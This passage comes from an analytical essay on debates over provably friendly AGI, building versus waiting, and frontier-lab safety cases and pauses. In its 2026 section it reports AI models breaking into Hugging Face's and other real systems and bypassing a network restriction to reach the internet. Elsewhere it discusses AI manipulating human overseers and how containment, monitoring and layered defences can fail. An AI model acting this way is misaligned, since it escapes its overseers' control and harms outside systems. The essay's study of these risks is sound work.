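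He is right about how people build things, but Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on random choice. Yudkowsky had explained it at a 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, with Muehlhauser and three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. He used a version of his smiling-face example, in which an AI had made people happy in 10,000 trials, but only because it had no other way of producing smiles. Its programmers had the best intentions when they trained it on people, but they knew only how it had behaved so far.

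Steinhardt and Amodei objected, much as Hibbard had, that an AI that understood people so well was unlikely to have so crude a goal. Yudkowsky replied that it was the programmers who had misunderstood, because they thought the AI was pursuing happiness.

The book makes a similar argument from evolution, which the critical review *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* summarises. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but people became cleverer and stopped following that "directive". Few men donate as much sperm as they can, though it would be an excellent way to pass on their genes. Evolution produced desires that led to children in our ancestors' environment, and people later found ways to satisfy those desires without having children.

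The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the premise does. It shows that long selection can leave a mind with goals that differ from what it was selected for, but not how often this happens when the people doing the selecting can examine the mind, change the training and try again, which evolution couldn't do.

### Whether human value is fragile

Yudkowsky's best-known example of the fragility of human values is a mind that has all of them except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience available and repeat it for ever, an outcome that people would find worthless.

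Goertzel answered that human value must be fairly robust, because it has changed a great deal, already takes many forms and will keep changing with technology. But the past changes all happened in human brains, which kept their capacity for boredom, affection and pain throughout. We can learn little from that history about what happens when someone copies most human values into a machine and leaves one out.

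In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt asked why an AI's values should be any more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that with beliefs "reality bites back". If a fault makes an AI believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and the working parts of the system can detect the error, whereas no observation will reveal a fault that changes a tenth of its values.

This is a good reason to expect errors in values to last longer than errors in beliefs, at least if the AI is left to itself. While people supervise it, their objections can correct its values much as reality corrects its beliefs. Goertzel pointed out in 2025 that training can meaningfully influence how language models behave, and he took this as a hint that machines can learn values. The experiments on emergent misalignment give some support to both men, since the damage from bad lessons spread widely but seemed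 easy to repair.

### Takeoff, and what would follow it

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't put odds on it. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual. His whole plan depends on this gradual path, because studying artificial toddlers is not a safe way to learn about AGI ethics if one might turn into a superintelligence overnight.

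The sixteen years since look more like his expectation than like a sudden jump from a modest system. In September 2026, OpenAI said that "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, but by then AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research under varying degrees of human supervision. Nobody has yet tested the premise, which is about what happens when these systems no longer need humans.

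Goertzel said in 2010 that he had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from an unproved design was to end well or badly. He said it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early AGIs. In 2025 he was more optimistic. He wrote that mammals are more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, that humans have a broader compassion than most other mammals, and that a mind able to improve itself would naturally tend towards nuance instead of the single-minded pursuit of a goal. But the fact that mammals feed and protect their young may explain their compassion better than their intelligence does, since octopuses are intelligent too and show little sign of compassion.

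More practically, he argues that people can influence the outcome by choosing the system's architecture, who controls it and what work it does while it learns. He thinks an AGI that thousands of groups helped to build and govern would be less likely to have narrow and destructive goals than one built by a single company. He says none of this guarantees a good result.

Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader commented under his essay that their claim is narrower and covers only superintelligence built with anything remotely like today's methods of training large networks. That narrower claim leaves room for a machine built another way, and Goertzel doesn't expect language models alone to reach AGI either. The two sides are closer on methods than their titles suggest, but they differ on whether Goertzel's alternative, which also lacks a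 proof, would be much safer.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the Scary Idea for his own reasons. In the Overcoming Bias post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If it could, he thought its creators would have little chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design, and even less if they were a small team working in secret to avoid helping reckless rivals.

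But Hanson thought the world economy would probably speed up greatly and suddenly, with machines doing most of the thinking, and that uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behaviour we would dislike. In that sense he considered a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely, but he saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon. He could accept that our descendants' values will differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors', and he thought an early attempt at world government would be more dangerous.

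If values drift because many systems compete, a proof about one of them won't stop the drift, since less scrupulous competitors can outgrow it. Anyone who wants to preserve human values in the world Hanson describes needs rules that bind everybody, which he was unwilling to recommend. His acceptance of the drift is also easier to share if the drift is gradual and leaves people alive, whereas the Scary Idea is about a future without human descendants of any kind.

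### Others may finish first

Even someone who accepts all four premises might decide not to wait, because other developers may not wait either. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (early 2013), Kaj Sotala and a co-author described the institute's plan as finding a perfect theory and then using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They agreed that the institute was ahead on theory, since hardly anybody else was working on it, but saw no reason to think it would be ahead on building. A team willing to use whatever methods worked, without worrying about safety, would have a decisive lead.

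People at the institute had told Sotala and his co-author that the theory would itself be a great advantage, since research on Friendliness involves basic design decisions that any AGI builder would need to make. The pair doubted this, because even a perfect theory of intelligence needs shortcuts before it can run on a real computer. Attempts to scale down AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, had produced only toy systems. The proof would not cover the shortcuts, so a "provably friendly" machine would need much the same imperfect safety measures as OpenCog.

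Muehlhauser largely agreed about speed. He told the 2013 meeting that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look quite different from a system designed for safety from the beginning. This was a good forecast, since a large neural network surrounded by tools, notes and other programs fits his description well.

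Sotala and his co-author also prefer a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. Multiplying the chance of success by the level of safety gives 16% for the first strategy and 10% for the second.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had met many people who thought their ideas had a 40% chance of working, when he knew the real chance was zero. He said he wanted to stop small risks from accumulating, not to achieve perfection for its own sake. If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals each time it rewrites itself, the chance that its goals are still intact is about 37% after a million rewrites and practically zero after a billion. A designer who thought he was accepting a 60% risk of disaster had therefore accepted a near certainty. Yudkowsky hoped that proof could remove the risk from each rewrite, because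 the rewriting happens inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable.

The arithmetic is correct if every error is independent and never corrected. An AI that rewrote itself a billion times without supervision might well meet those conditions, especially if he was right that nothing in the world corrects a mistaken value. Today's developers make new versions much less often and test each one, so they have some chance of catching a corrupted goal before it spreads. His argument becomes more relevant as they hand more of this work over to the AI.

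### Waiting for better tools

Karnofsky had a different reason for not trying to solve everything first. He accepted that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems about what an AI should value, but he thought people would do it far better once they had more advanced AI to experiment on. The right setting was one "where you're able to poke your AI", which didn't exist in 2013.

Yudkowsky thought this underestimated the danger of the experiments. He said that if someone gave him a concrete plan for keeping people in the loop, he could point out how it would kill them, probably because the AI would learn to manipulate them. He did accept statistical guarantees from testing. If a machine had passed 1,000 tests and the next case came from the same source, he was happy to trust the machine with that case. But he thought a superintelligence would act in conditions that no test of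 a weaker system could reproduce.

Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei similarly suggested that being safe and working properly might go together to some extent. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe.

They also discussed which parts of an AI need a proof. Yudkowsky was happy to put an ordinary machine-learning vision system inside a Friendly AI, since it only supplies beliefs about the world. He wanted much stricter standards for anything that chose actions, and the strictest for whatever controlled the AI's changes to itself. He thought a builder could freely add parts like the vision system to a safe design, but probably couldn't assemble a powerful collection of parts first and add a safe design afterwards.

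Researchers now have the kind of laboratory Karnofsky described. They have found a pattern of "bad characters" inside GPT-4o, which they could not have done with any system available in 2013, and AI agents now devise alignment training themselves. This work has uncovered facts about how trained systems go wrong that the theorists had not predicted, though it has not produced an agreed account of what an AI should value.

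### A simple model of the choice

A careful group that could build an AGI now has to compare that with waiting. Let the following be probabilities:

- g, that a proved system turns out well;
- b, that a system turns out well if the group builds carefully now, without a proof;
- r, that an unproved system turns out well if others build it;
- p, that the group finds a proof if it has the time;
- q, that others build first.

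Building now has a probability b of a good outcome. Waiting produces a proved system only if nobody else builds first and the group finds the proof, which has a probability of (1 − q)p. In every other case, the model assumes that others eventually build an unproved system. The chance of a good outcome from waiting is therefore

(1 − q)p × g + [1 − (1 − q)p] × r.

This is greater than b when

(1 − q)p > (b − r) / (g − r).

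The right-hand side is the improvement from care without a proof, divided by the improvement from a proof. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They assume g = 0.99, p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, so (1 − q)p = 0.15.

| View of unproved AGI | b | r | Waiting wins if (1 − q)p exceeds | Chance of a good outcome from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It turns out well about half the time | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.57 | Build |
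| It is nearly always a disaster | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 | Wait |
| It is a disaster unless the builders are careful | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.19 | Build |

People who hold the two views can agree on the chance of finding a proof and the chance that others build first. They can even agree that careful builders are a fifth more likely to succeed than careless ones. They still reach opposite conclusions because only one side believes that unproved designs nearly always end badly.

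The last row shows that the premise has to apply to careful builders too. If care without a proof raises the chance of success from 5% to 60%, the group should build, however dangerous everyone else's systems are. So the case for waiting depends on care making very little difference. Yudkowsky said much the same when he put the real chance of those 40% ideas at zero, while Goertzel and Pitt try to show the opposite with nine suggestions for improving the odds. The premises about random minds, fragile values and takeoff matter here because they are reasons to think b is low. A hard takeoff, for example, would leave careful builders no time to correct a mistake.

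The timing objection concerns q, the probability that others build first. If q is 0.95, (1 − q)p is at most 0.05, even if the group is certain to find a proof. Waiting is then the worse choice on the first and third views, but it is still the better choice on the second if p is above about 0.21.

Waiting may also lead to deaths that AGI could have prevented. One commenter told Goertzel that building AGI without being 100% sure of its safety was like committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered that avoiding AGI because of speculative worries amounted to "killing my grandma", since an advanced AGI could surely help to cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. If AGI would have saved them all, a ten-year delay causes a loss of about 0.07, on a scale where the death of everyone alive is a loss of 1. Adding this to b − r raises the threshold from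 0.20 to about 0.35 on the first view and from 0.01 to about 0.09 on the second. Somebody who also counts future generations would give the delay far less weight, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

The model leaves out some of the group's options. The group could divide its effort between a proof and stopgap measures, as Sotala and his co-author recommended, although they admitted that a small institute might do better to stick to the theory and leave the stopgaps to the people building AGI. The group might also try to change what others do. A group that builds could help its rivals by publishing its work, and so increase q for anyone still waiting. A group that waits could try to persuade the others to wait too.

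### MIRI turns from research to policy

MIRI spent most of the 2010s trying to raise p. Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting that he had shifted MIRI's emphasis from strategy to technical research at the beginning of that year, partly because nobody else was going to do it. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing the results to a random AGI project thirty years later. He expected them to help only a project that had taken safety extremely seriously from the start.

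The research produced work on Löb's theorem and logical induction, but no design for a Friendly AI. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was now very unlikely to succeed in time, and that MIRI would prioritise policy and public communication. It wanted governments to agree to stop development of more powerful AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes that case to the public.

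In terms of the model, MIRI had come to think p was very low in the time available and had turned to lowering q. Muehlhauser had already remarked in 2013 that many more approaches would be open if somebody could convince the whole world to stop building AI.

Goertzel considers this nearly impossible and also harmful. In 2010 he wrote that the race would not halt voluntarily. In the title of a May 2024 post on his Substack, *Eurykosmotron*, he called provably safe AGI "Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In his 2025 essay he warns that fear could drive development underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or lead to regulation that gives a small elite control. I think he is partly right. A ban that only careful developers obeyed would be worse than no ban, because it would replace b with r, but one that everyone obeyed would gain time for a proof, or for Karnofsky's experiments on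 existing systems. So the proposal depends mostly on enforcement, and we can learn little about that from a theorem or an early AGI.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

While MIRI was changing course, companies kept releasing AI systems to the public without waiting for a proof. Neither a takeoff nor human extinction followed. This is only weak evidence against the Scary Idea, which concerns AI much more capable than those systems. It is better evidence for the timing objection, because developers who didn't wait for a proof built all the leading systems.

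In 2026 some of those systems did things their developers had not authorised. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In September, a model in training at OpenAI bypassed a network restriction and gained limited internet access.

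These containment failures led to pauses. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The two main reasons, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, were the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of cyberattack ability. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

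The new automated monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. By November, according to IT之家, a central control could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

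Much of this resembles what Goertzel proposed in 2010. People built early systems, found out how they misbehaved, and paused while they worked out what to do. The harm was limited enough for them to learn from it. But he worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI than about AGI acting by itself, and these incidents happened during the developers' own training and tests.

Yudkowsky had also predicted something like this in the comments on Sotala's article. He accepted that automatic tripwires were useful because they might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for its builders to abandon it, but he expected careless builders to detect a problem, correct it and announce that the AI was back on track. OpenAI did carry on with the same general kind of model. Whether that was careless depends on what it corrected. It worked on tightening its networks, which removes an opportunity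 to misbehave, and on improving training, which might remove the tendency. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, and so relies heavily on security and isolation during research. Those protections are harder to maintain as models get better at breaking into computer systems.

### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei, the sceptic at MIRI's 2013 meeting, now runs Anthropic. At the meeting he doubted that using statistical methods whose workings nobody could inspect would necessarily make an AI dangerous. By September 2026 he was calling for slower development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, but the companies had not agreed on basic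 standards for independent evaluation.

OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It also proposed international standards for measuring progress in self-improvement, judging safeguards and reporting incidents. InfoCom explains that each government would decide whether to put these standards into law, and that OpenAI did not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models.

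In a later post, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how developers would show that their safeguards were adequate. It also reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors.

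This is the timing objection again, now from a company leading the race. If one developer pauses for 11 days, q hardly changes for anyone waiting for a proof, because its rivals keep working. A limit on every developer could lower q considerably, and it would also give careful builders without a proof more time for testing. But a leading company may gain from rules that suit its own methods, which is one of the dangers Goertzel had in mind when he wrote about regulation.

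These proposals call for evidence that the safeguards are good enough, but none would make developers wait for a proof. This raises the question of what such evidence should look like.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long answered this question with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show why releasing a system in a particular way would be safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that the argument must be defensible and that it covers a particular context. For example, an argument that a reactor is safe in one place doesn't show that it would be safe on an earthquake fault.

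Suppose the hospital wants a safety case for its cart. The main claim might be that the cart is acceptably safe for carrying medicines on the second floor during visiting hours. The engineer divides this into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The cart never exceeds 2.1 metres per second on a level floor | A proof about the speed limiter, and tests of the motor |
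| The second floor has no ramps | A survey of the building |
| The cart stops before it hits a stationary obstacle | A calculation, and measurements of the brakes |
| It won't seriously injure someone who steps out in front of it | Crash tests at full speed with a padded bumper |
| Only the right ward can open the medicine drawer | Tests of the lock, and records from six months' use elsewhere |

Only one line of the table includes a proof. The survey supports an assumption that the proof needs, and the crash tests cover a child who steps out too late for the brakes. A reviewer can challenge any line, for example by pointing out that the bumper tests used an adult-sized dummy. She can also object that a line is missing, such as one about what happens if all the carts charge at once.

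A safety case therefore requires less than the Singularity Institute wanted, because the evidence can include tests and experience, and "acceptably safe" allows some risk. It requires more than trial and error, because the builders have to make their argument before they go ahead, and stop if they can't. It also shows which claims everything else depends on, and a proof would be most useful for those.

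On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

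The proposed documents cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the developers contain the model and how they monitor it. 卜 describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

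The dissenting report is a good idea, since people who want to finish a training run are poor judges of their own argument for continuing it. But everyone with a veto works for a company that falls behind its competitors when it stops training. OpenAI would give its internal oversight bodies access to the documents and let auditors check whether the arguments are valid. How much this helps depends on whether the auditors can force a pause.

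The guidelines also cover only part of the danger. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI described a review before each stage from research to public release, with four layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm.

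How much the layers add depends on whether they fail together. If each of four layers fails in 10% of attacks, and the failures are independent, all four fail in one attack in 10,000. If the same trick defeats all of them, they all fail in one attack in ten. Commenters on Sotala's article argued about this in 2013. One thought that several imperfect layers must be safer than any single one. Another expected a superhuman AI to find a shared weakness that no human had thought of. Tests can reveal shared weaknesses, but only those that the testers, or the AI systems they use as attackers, can find. For this reason, OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its own containment.

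A safety case for training is also harder to make than the hospital's because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The hospital's engineer can examine her cart, which will be the same next month, but a company about to continue a training run has to use evidence from weaker models to argue that it can produce the next one safely. This is reasonable when the next model is only slightly more capable, and frequent reviews during training would keep the steps small. When a run produces an ability that nobody expected, the evidence may no longer apply. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers could not learn from 10,000 successful trials what their AI would do once it could make smiles directly.
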